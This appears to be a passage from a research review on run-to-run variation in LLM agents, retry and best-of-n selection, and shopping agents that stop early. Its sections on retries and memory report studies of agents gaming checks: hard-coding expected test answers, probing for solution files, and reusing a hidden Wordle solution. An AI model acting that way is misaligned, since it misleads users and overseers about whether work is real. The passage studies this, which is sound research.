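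Later methods try to avoid this slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing a repeatable answer could cut a server's output by 56 per cent, because it forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels. Its alternative generates tokens at normal speed, checks them under fixed conditions and goes back if the results differ. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels but controls the size and shape of the work they receive. It processed 15 to 324 per cent more than the rewritten kernels did. *Vosti* (2026) points out that other server operations, such as splitting long prompts or reusing stored calculations, can also change the result.

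Setting a seed does not solve this problem because these differences arise in the probabilities, not in the random draws (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of graphics processors could also alter a model's answers considerably, especially for models that write long chains of reasoning.

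## Why do two runs of the same agent end differently, and what do retries change?

A language model becomes an agent when a scaffold, the software around it, carries out its requests and shows it the results. At each step, the model reads the whole conversation so far and writes a response, which may include a tool call such as a file search. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model ends its work or reaches a limit. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define a run's trajectory as the full sequence of text it contains:

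τ = P ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here P is the opening prompt, each G is a response from the model, each R is the tool output that follows, and ⊕ joins the pieces. Each response depends on everything before it, so one different word early on changes the probabilities of all later tokens. It can also lead to a different tool call, and two runs of the same task may then be working from different information.

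### How much do scores vary between runs?

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on SWE-Bench Verified, which contains 500 real software problems from GitHub and uses automated tests to check each fix. They used three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds (their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym) and at two temperatures (the recommended one and zero). Running each of the 12 configurations ten times on every problem produced 60,000 trajectories.

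For each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A single run of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent could have scored anywhere from 28.8 to 32.4 per cent. Many papers claim improvements of two or three points after running each system once, but luck alone can produce a gap of that size.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, for the numerical reasons described in the previous section. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.5 points at the recommended temperatures and between 1.0 and 1.8 at zero. Temperature zero also cut DeepSWE-preview's average score in nano-agent from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent, while Devstral-2's score in the same scaffold barely changed. The scaffold could matter even more. Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent of the problems in nano-agent and 34.9 per cent in R2E-Gym. Nano-agent allowed 500 tool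 calls per run and R2E-Gym allowed 100, but the scaffolds also differ in other ways.

### Tasks that an agent solves only sometimes

A benchmark score averages over hundreds of tasks, so lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out. To see how much individual results vary, researchers use two other measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

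pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that solves a task in three of ten runs has a pass@5 of 92 per cent and a pass^5 of zero. Averaging over all tasks gives the benchmark figures. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks on which five runs disagree:

| Agent | One run succeeds (pass@1) | At least one of five (pass@5) | All five (pass^5) | Five runs disagree |
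|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

For DeepSWE-preview, then, the result depends on luck for more than a third of the tasks, but the task itself also matters. If the agent had the same 34.4 per cent chance on every task, five runs would solve 88 per cent of tasks at least once and only 0.5 per cent every time. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

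The largest gain from retrying came from Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, where pass@5 was 24.9 points higher than pass@1. Retries can therefore help even when the software does no random sampling.

### Can one token decide the outcome?

Runs of the same agent diverge very early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature zero. For all three models, the first difference usually came within the first 1 per cent of the trajectory.

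In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a tool for building websites, divides lists into pages. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

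This does not prove that token 94 decided the outcome, since the runs had many later chances to diverge. Two successful runs also differ early. Testing this properly requires going back to that token, trying the alternatives, and finishing the text many times from each.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, where a different choice of token leads to very different answers. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to generate one answer to each question. At each token in that answer, they took every alternative to which the model gave a probability of at least 5 per cent, generated 30 continuations from each, and compared the final answers.

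In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until about the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". From then on, the most likely answer was Mia Sara. In other cases, the most likely answer changed at a token with little apparent meaning. In a mathematics problem, it depended on whether the model next wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

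In most tasks, a statistical test found no abrupt shift in most answers. The share of answers with at least one shift was 63 per cent for a letter puzzle, 27 to 43 per cent for mathematics and knowledge questions, 7 per cent for short stories and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips.

That test follows only the answer the model actually wrote. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of completing an answer without drawing any token that greatly changes the likely outcome, which averaged between 13 and 33 per cent, depending on the task. Some of the apparent changes in outcome may be noise, because each alternative had only 30 continuations. GPT-3.5 also had no tools in this test, whereas an agent may see an error message and recover, or act on its mistake and make things worse.

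### Longer tasks and stronger models

Small differences between runs have more time to grow in office work that takes hundreds of steps. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 106 such tasks in real web applications, resetting the applications to the same state before each run. On one personnel task, three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 6 and 19 out of 28 points. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80, 70 and 10 per cent, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 10 per cent every time. These are selected cases. Across the four models they ran repeatedly, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt.

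Shi and colleagues attribute the differences to "bifurcation points", such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough steps left to finish the task. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by rerunning the agents from those points. The timing of background processes could also have differed between runs, because resetting the applications fixes only the starting state.

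The strongest models of late 2026 can be very consistent on problems they are able to solve. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in each of three runs. The cheaper GPT-6-Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 in every run.

Results vary between runs again when the tasks are harder. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks chosen to be difficult for current systems. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. *PLE* (2026), another engineering benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 5.5's average score had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.8 points across three runs, but its results on individual tasks varied substantially. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same contrast in much weaker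 models.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues report that consistency improved more slowly than accuracy across 15 models released over two years. They define an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it in half its runs therefore becomes less consistent as it improves, which may explain part of the lag.

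### Different ends or different routes?

Two runs can take different routes to the same result, reach different results while pursuing the same goal, or pursue different goals. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish the first case from the other two by also measuring trajectory consistency, which compares how often the runs take each kind of action and in what order.

*ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the screens and menus in cars. Its developers ran six tests five times each, and whenever runs of the same test reached a verdict, the verdicts agreed. The variation came mainly from runs that hit a retry or step limit first. In these tests, the search determined whether the agent finished but had no visible effect on what it concluded.

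Research agents can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents decide from simulated data whether financial returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data disagreed 12 per cent of the time with an Opus model, 15 per cent with Sol and 20 per cent with Terra. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the software study, was far less consistent, with all three of its runs agreeing on 45 per cent of the samples with no real effect and 15 per cent of those with a weak effect.

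The runs reach different conclusions, though they may all have had the same goal of answering correctly. A different choice of statistical method early in the analysis could be enough to explain this. Most agent benchmarks reveal even less, because they record only whether a run passed. An agent that fails by putting code in the wrong place gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a file, and a real fix gets the same score as a change that passes the tests without solving the problem.

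Two runs would be stronger evidence of different goals if their results served different purposes, for example if one repaired a program and the other rewrote the tests so that the broken program passed. Even this would be ambiguous, because the agent might have aimed only to pass the tests in both runs and discovered in only one that it could rewrite them. These studies show that the search affects what agents do and often whether they succeed, but not that an agent's goal changes from run to run.

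### Retrying until a check passes

Because success depends partly on luck, people often rerun an agent until its work passes a check. This is a restart in the sense used earlier for solvers. A solver normally verifies exactly that its answer meets the stated conditions, but an agent's work often gets only an imperfect check, such as a set of software tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways coding agents can pass such tests without doing the job, such as writing code that works only for the examples in the visible tests or changing the outputs that the tests expect.

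Suppose each try has a 10 per cent chance of an honest pass, a 5 per cent chance of a shortcut that passes, and an 85 per cent chance of failure. Call these chances h, s and f. The user accepts a shortcut on try j if the first j − 1 tries fail and the next is a shortcut, which has probability f^(j−1) · s. Adding this up over k tries gives

accepted shortcuts = s · (1 − f^k) / (h + s)

accepted honest work = h · (1 − f^k) / (h + s)

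| Tries allowed | Honest work accepted | Shortcut accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 25.7% | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| No limit | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

With the same model, instructions and check, allowing ten tries instead of one raises the share of tasks that end in an accepted shortcut from 5 to about 27 per cent. Shortcuts still make up one third of the accepted work, because the factor containing k is the same in both formulas. Someone who inspects only accepted work would therefore notice no change in its quality.

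The share stays constant because the check gives every passing answer the same score, whether it came from honest work or a shortcut. The model's own two-to-one odds therefore determine which kind of passing answer a run ends with.

Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how much harm a shortcut does. If it does less than twice as much harm as an honest pass does good, and tries use no resources, every extra try helps on average. If it does more than twice as much, even the first try does more harm than good on average. In this example, the best choice is therefore either to make no tries or to allow as many as possible.

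### When tasks differ

Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes many retries worse than this calculation suggests. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 60 per cent chance of an honest pass and a 2 per cent chance of a shortcut on each try. The others are hard, with chances of 1 and 5 per cent respectively. With one try per task, shortcuts make up 10 per cent of accepted work. With up to ten, they make up 29 per cent, because the agent soon finishes the easy tasks and most later tries go to the hard ones. If a shortcut does four times as much harm as an honest pass does good, the best limit in this example is two tries per task.

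Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in simple programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to identify the wrong ones. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of tries. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

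They also point out that retries can only help so much. In the first example above, unlimited tries produce honest work on two thirds of tasks, so a stronger model that honestly solves 70 per cent on its first try still does better. Many of the wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues examined had ordinary bugs, such as mishandling an empty list, and were not attempts to trick the tests, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

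The models in that study are old, but imperfect checks remain common. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that automatic grading accepted more solutions than manual grading, regardless of how many samples the models drew, and that such errors were more common on harder problems. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, cite a finding that 7.8 per cent of patches for SWE-bench, the source of SWE-Bench Verified, were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' own tests. Some of the successes among the 60,000 runs may therefore also be false.

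The chance of a shortcut also depends heavily on the task. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents wrote the expected test answers directly into their programs on 0 to 2.1 per cent of 145 clearly stated problems. They did so on 22 to 44 per cent of the ambiguous problems, though there were only nine.

Newer models still look for shortcuts. Fu and colleagues had agents repair faults in running software systems and found attempts to game the checks in all ten models they tested, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their broadest category covered undesirable behaviour such as probing for solution files, and most of these actions did not affect the outcome. The AI judges they used to classify runs sometimes disagreed.

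### When the agent remembers earlier tries

The calculations so far assume that each try starts afresh. An agent that keeps its memory between tries can learn from its failures, but it can also learn how to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a hidden way to see the solution. Three models, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sometimes used it. They often played several games before finding it, and after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never used it in this setting.

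Memory could considerably change the results of retrying. Suppose the chance of an honest pass stays at 10 per cent, but the chance of a shortcut starts at 5 per cent and rises by 5 points after each failure. After five tries, the user has accepted a shortcut on 43 per cent of tasks and honest work on 34 per cent. Shortcuts make up more than half of the accepted work, compared with one third if their chance had stayed at 5 per cent.

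### Best-of-n: letting a scorer choose

Best-of-n sampling often uses a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer, to pick the winner. Unlike a pass-or-fail check, a reward model also ranks the acceptable answers, so it can pick one that the first model rarely produces over one that it produces often.

With the same chances of 10, 5 and 85 per cent, a flawed scorer that ranks shortcuts above honest work picks a shortcut whenever the samples include one. That happens 40 per cent of the time with ten samples and 99 per cent of the time with 100. A scorer that ranks honest work first would pick it 65 per cent of the time with ten samples and almost always with 100. As n grows, the result depends more on the scorer's ranking and less on the model's two-to-one odds in favour of honest work.

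A standard formula measures how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Without ties, one random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence, the measure of distance from the previous section, is the average of the logarithm of that density:

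KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n answers. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the result as an upper bound and credits it to work by Beirami and colleagues and by Mroueh in 2024. The formula contains only n, so the scorer's quality doesn't affect how far the answers move.

The last column below shows why a small divergence is no guarantee of safety. It gives the chance of selecting a flawed kind of answer that the model produces once in 1,000 tries and the scorer rates above everything else:

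| Samples (n) | Divergence | Average position of the selected answer | Chance of selecting the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.99 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 63.2% |

Even a scorer with no systematic preference for bad answers can lead to a bad choice. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring answer tends to be one the scorer has overrated, and drawing more samples gives the scorer more chances to make a large error.

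They tested this using 12,600 answers to each prompt from a small language model. They used an established reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained much smaller scorers to imitate its preferences. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the training labels to simulate disagreement between human raters. As n grew, the small scorers' ratings of the selected answers kept rising, but in many cases true quality rose at first and then fell. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment by Dubois and colleagues, also with 25 per cent label noise, in which quality declined beyond 16 samples.

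Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. If so, a developer with some reliable quality ratings can find the turning point and stop there. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. If an answer's quality is 0.05 + 0.05u − 0.1u¹⁰ + 0.144u¹⁰⁰, the average peaks at n = 2, falls until n = 20 and then rises past its earlier peak. The conclusion holds when quality itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. The theorem also allows average quality to keep improving with n, so best-of-n does not always go wrong.

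One remedy is to give the scorer less control. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and then picks among them at random, with weights that increase with the score:

P(answer i) ∝ exp(λ · scoreᵢ)

At λ = 0, each of the n answers is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its score. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In a test where the scorer was wrong only about its top 5 per cent of answers, Khalaf and colleagues found that a well-chosen λ raised true quality by about 10 per cent over best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. Here too, choosing λ well requires some reliable ratings of true quality.

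Another approach penalises answers that stray too far from the model's usual ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that one such method improved little on ordinary best-of-n, probably because best-of-n already diverges little from the model's usual answers. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so a million samples would bring it to only 12.8.

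## Do agents take the first acceptable option they meet?

Best-of-n sampling compares all its candidates before picking one. A shopping agent, however, may see its options one at a time and buy one before it has seen the rest. Its choice can then depend on which seller answers first or which product is listed first on a website.

### A market run by agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulates a market in which language model agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches a directory and messages the businesses it finds. A business's agent answers questions and sends order proposals, each listing items and a price. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it. Customers want either restaurant meals or a contractor's services, and each request names one to three items and one or two features, such as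 outdoor seating.

The customer's utility from a purchase is

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. Each agent was told to find a business that met all the requirements at the lowest price, so the stated objective ranks any two suitable proposals by price alone.

Bansal and colleagues tested for order effects with three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of the three positions in the search results almost equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, strongly preferred the last position, picking the third business in 57.1 per cent of restaurant searches and 66.7 per cent of contractor searches.

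The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more than the order of the search results. Agents chose the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, although the gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, at 60 per cent against 13.3 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that search results arrive together as a list, whereas an agent can pay for the first proposal before the second arrives.

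### Why identical offers are a weak test

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were satisficing, or taking the first acceptable offer, instead of comparing offers. But the user loses nothing when an agent takes the first of three identical offers. An agent that waited for all three, compared them and kept the earliest in a tie would produce the same result.

The two kinds of agent differ only when the offers do. Suppose a customer values a meal at $24 and will accept any price up to $14. Restaurants A and B both meet the requirements:

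| Offers, in order of arrival | Agent that takes the first acceptable offer | Agent that compares both and keeps the first in a tie |
|---|---|---|
| A at $13, then B at $9 | A (utility $11) | B (utility $15) |
| B at $9, then A at $13 | B (utility $15) | B (utility $15) |
| A at $11, then B at $11 | A (utility $13) | A (utility $13) |

Reversing the first list changes the satisficer's choice and the customer's utility by $4, while the agent that compares both offers buys from B in either order. The two agents behave the same way in the last row, which is the only one that resembles the test with identical businesses.

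In Rubinstein and Salant's model of choice from lists, reordering the options can change a maximiser's choice only among those tied for best. If one suitable offer is plainly cheaper than the others and an agent's choice still changes with the order, the agent is not reliably choosing the lowest price.

An early purchase is also weak evidence of what the agent prefers. Economists usually infer from a choice of A over B that the chooser likes A at least as much. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, in *Search, Choice, and Revealed Preference* (2011), point out that this inference fails if the chooser may never have found B. They propose recording how a provisional choice changes during the search. A switch from A to B is evidence of a preference for B, because the chooser had found both by then. If someone with a fixed threshold ends up with an option below it, they must have searched the whole list,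 so their final choice is also evidence of what they prefer. An agent's log can provide similar evidence because it records which offers had arrived when the agent paid.

### More options, worse purchases

Bansal and colleagues write that agents effectively exclude even superior proposals that arrive late, but they report no test in which a better offer came second or third. Their experiment on the number of search results gives only indirect evidence. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, they compared lists of 3 results with lists of 100. Consumer welfare, the sum of all customers' utilities, was 4.3 per cent lower with the longer lists for GPT-4o, 44 per cent lower for GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent lower for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may be weak evidence of how it performs with more reasoning.

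Having more options would not hurt an agent that compared everything it found, apart from the extra effort of searching. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses, whose early proposals they then accept. This may explain part of the loss, but most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, and contacting more businesses was not associated with better results. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 seem to have become worse at choosing whom to contact with longer lists. If so, much of the loss occurred before any proposal arrived.

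The loss also depends on the quality of the list. When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. The first proposal from such a shortlist will usually be good, so an agent loses little by accepting it.

### Does position on the page outweigh price?

Shopping pages show several products at once, so researchers can study the effect of position separately from the effect of waiting. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues showed agents a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the positions and varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional labels. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one of the products 4.5 per cent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the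 second or third column of the top row. Moving the product from the bottom right to the top left corner produced only about half that increase.

They also expressed the effect as a price increase. A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could raise its price by 113 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 91 per cent with GPT-4.1 or 17 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and still expect the same sales. Position could therefore outweigh substantial price differences as well as break exact ties. Yet the agents were told only that the user wanted a good product of a certain type and had no particular requirements. Without a stated trade-off between price and ratings, it is hard to say how much a user lost when position changed an agent's choice.

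The favoured position varied between models and between versions of one model. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly avoided the top row, while the released version had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing a product there. In a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect in Gemini. Later versions of the study added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. These were better at simple tasks with a clear best choice, but they still showed strong position effects, which differed between models.

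When products differ in price and little else, position seems to matter less. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that an agent choosing between two products picked the first in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 per cent when the listings gave it little other basis for choosing. A test found no evidence that position distorted the response to price. When two products were identical except that one cost 10 per cent more, GPT-4o bought the more expensive one about 1 per cent of the time. This pattern is consistent with using position to break ties, but it does not hold for every model. Llama-3.1-8B followed position so closely that the analysis excluded it.

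Some other small models also choose by position more than by quality. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found strong order effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano that customer ratings did not offset. Among 30 people who made 50 choices each, the order effect was only 4 percentage points.

More recent comparisons suggest that an option's position in a list affects agents less than people. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared them with field data on people in *Does Rank Still Matter?* The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of inspection by less. Some agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, which would not be expected if they took the first acceptable option. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort. *LLM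 Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found evidence of much weaker position bias in agents than in people when both chose songs from a list. It adds that even a small bias could matter if agents see one another's recommendations, because a group could converge on whatever was at the top early on.

### Choosing between tools

Agents also choose between similar tools, such as two email services, based on descriptions in their prompt. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave models two tools with identical descriptions. Two small models chose the first tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. Order mattered most when the descriptions gave the agent no other basis for choosing, so it again acted like a tie-breaking rule.

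The direction of the order effect varied, though. When one tool's description praised it but also mentioned a limit too low for the task, one of the two models strongly favoured whichever tool came second. Order also didn't always matter. Given five tools, DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose the one with the most sales-heavy description in every trial, wherever it appeared.

If two tools are interchangeable, their order in the list doesn't matter to the user, but it matters to their suppliers because the first position may bring one of them most of the business, much as an arbitrary schedule can favour one of two identical power stations. Researchers who want to measure other influences on tool choice have to cancel out the effect of order. *BiasBusters* (2025), which used groups of five interchangeable tools, ran every query five times and rotated the list each time. *PriceBench* (2026),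 a test of booking agents, treats the absence of a first-proposal effect as a precondition for identifying a model's preferences.

### When a better option comes later

To test whether taking the first acceptable option harms users, researchers need a product that is clearly best for the user and a way to make the agent encounter other acceptable products first. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built such a test from nine simulated online marketplaces. Each task has hard requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and preferences, such as the lowest weight. Exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every preference, so the agent faces no trade-offs.

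The agent attempts each task in two versions of a marketplace. The control version presents the products neutrally. The other uses eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, biased ranking and extra charges that appear later, to steer buyers towards a random set of products that never includes the best one. Both versions offer the same products at the same true prices. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6 per cent of control runs and 17.3 per cent of runs with steering.

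The largest catalogue had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90 per cent of control runs but in none of the 50 runs with steering. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the hard requirements, although a better one was further down. This is much stronger evidence of harmful early stopping than the test with identical businesses, because the control runs show that the model could find the best product in a catalogue this large.

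All eight techniques were active in those runs, so the results do not show the effect of order alone. Li and colleagues also tested each technique separately in a smaller shop with about 70 products per task. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product every time in the control version, 75 per cent of the time under biased ranking and 63.3 per cent with sponsored placement. More reasoning was not enough in the 88-page catalogue, but it helped in the smaller shop. With all eight techniques active there, the success rate was 51.7 per cent at low effort and 90 per cent at high effort.

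Stopping early was only part of the problem. In another experiment, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterward, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Most of the change therefore came from how agents judged the product after finding it.

The order in which a request listed two qualities also affected how the agent compared products. In five tasks in the largest catalogue, Li and colleagues asked for a product with two equally important qualities, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, and swapped which came first. GPT-5.6-Sol never found the best product in these runs. Among the products it inspected, it bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned quality in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Li and colleagues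 counted only inspected products so that they could separate how the agent compared products from how it searched for them, as Caplin and Dean recommend.

Selling agents can also settle too soon. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an untrained selling agent that received three opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50. It pursued the buyer with the slightly higher bid, whose budget was $25.40, and never approached the others, one of whom had a budget of $40.11. In a second negotiation, the untrained agent accepted $19.00, just 25 cents above its cost, and captured 1.5 per cent of the available gain. After reinforcement learning, the agent held out for $32.50 and captured 84.7 per cent. These are single negotiations chosen as illustrations, but a better deal did exist, and the untrained agent missed it by settling early.

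### When stopping early makes sense

Looking further takes time and money, so an agent shouldn't always examine every option. If p is the lowest price so far, P the unknown next price and c the cost of obtaining it, another look is worthwhile when

E[max(p − P, 0)] > c

The left side is the average saving. A higher offer counts as no saving because the agent can keep the one it has. If each new price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $16, the average saving is (p − 8)²/16. Another offer would therefore save an agent holding restaurant A's $13 offer $1.56 on average, compared with about 6 cents if it held B's $9 offer.

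The best rule in this case is a form of satisficing whose threshold depends on the cost of search. If each new offer costs 25 cents to obtain, the agent should accept the first price of $10 or less. If it costs 1 cent, the agent should hold out for $8.40 or less. Software can usually query another seller more cheaply than a person can, so it should generally hold out for a lower price. If the agent knows all the remaining offers are identical to the first, it should accept the first at once, since waiting can only add costs.

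*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an agent that can keep searching for missing information or ask a busy person. Another search is worthwhile if its cost is less than its chance of success multiplied by what success would save, which is the cost of the person's answer plus the cost of waiting for it. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, keep searching while waiting, and stop at a second threshold if the person still hasn't replied.

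These rules need a reasonable estimate of what another search would bring. *CaRT* (2025), on training agents to decide when they have enough information, cites evidence that ordinary language models predict their own chances of success poorly, even in simple settings. An agent may also fail to use the estimates it has. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) asked search agents to judge the results they retrieved and found that these judgements rarely determined when they stopped. Two small Qwen models answered early regardless of their judgements. When allowed to answer without evidence, one of them stopped sooner, but still without regard to the evidence. Agents that were told their search budget tended to stop when it ran out. So an early stop does not show that an agent has found something it considers good enough, let alone that it has weighed whether looking further is worthwhile.

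The argument that stopping early saves effort also assumes that the options seen so far are representative of the rest. Li and colleagues accept that stopping after a few acceptable products is reasonable when the first results are an unbiased sample. But a marketplace that controls the order can fill the first page with mediocre products, so that the agent underestimates what it would gain from looking at the second.

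They tried to correct this with a tool that GPT-5.6-Sol could use before paying, to check whether it had searched thoroughly enough and whether any missing fact could change its choice. In the large catalogue with steering, the tool alone raised the success rate from zero to 66.7 per cent, and adding a fixed written statement of the user's requirements raised it to 80 per cent. An instruction alone to search broadly and check before buying achieved only 13.3 per cent. In the smaller shop, with the cheaper GPT-5.6-Terra, the instruction made runs take 2.2 times as long and the full system made them take 2.6 times as long, which may be worthwhile for a major purchase such as a laptop but not for a minor one.

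## Does knowing an agent's goal let anyone predict what it will do?

An observer who knows an agent's goal can predict whatever the good ways of reaching it all have in common. In the six-vertex kidney pool, knowing the objective is enough to predict that patient 3, who is in every optimal plan, will get a transplant, but not that patient 1 will. Similarly, a strong chess program in a won position will probably win, but its next move may depend on the details of its search.

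Let G be the set of options good enough for an agent to accept, and q(x) the chance that its search picks option x. If the agent always ends up with something in G, the chance that the result has some feature F is

P(F) = the sum of q(x) over all options in G that have F

This equals 1 if every option in G has the feature, regardless of how the search works. If only some have it, the value depends on which options the search favours. Even a feature that 99 per cent of the options share can be rare if the search strongly favours the other 1 per cent. Much of the debate about the dangers of advanced AI is about what G contains, how the search picks from it, and whether the agent reliably ends up in G at all.

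### Failures as noise

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, proposed in the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He argued that the common fear of a very capable AI skillfully pursuing a slightly wrong goal rests on an untested assumption of "supercoherence", meaning that the AI would pursue its goal far more consistently than any person or institution does.

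He tested the idea with a small survey. Four people listed a total of 60 machine learning models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five raters ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals could explain their behaviour. Within each category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence.

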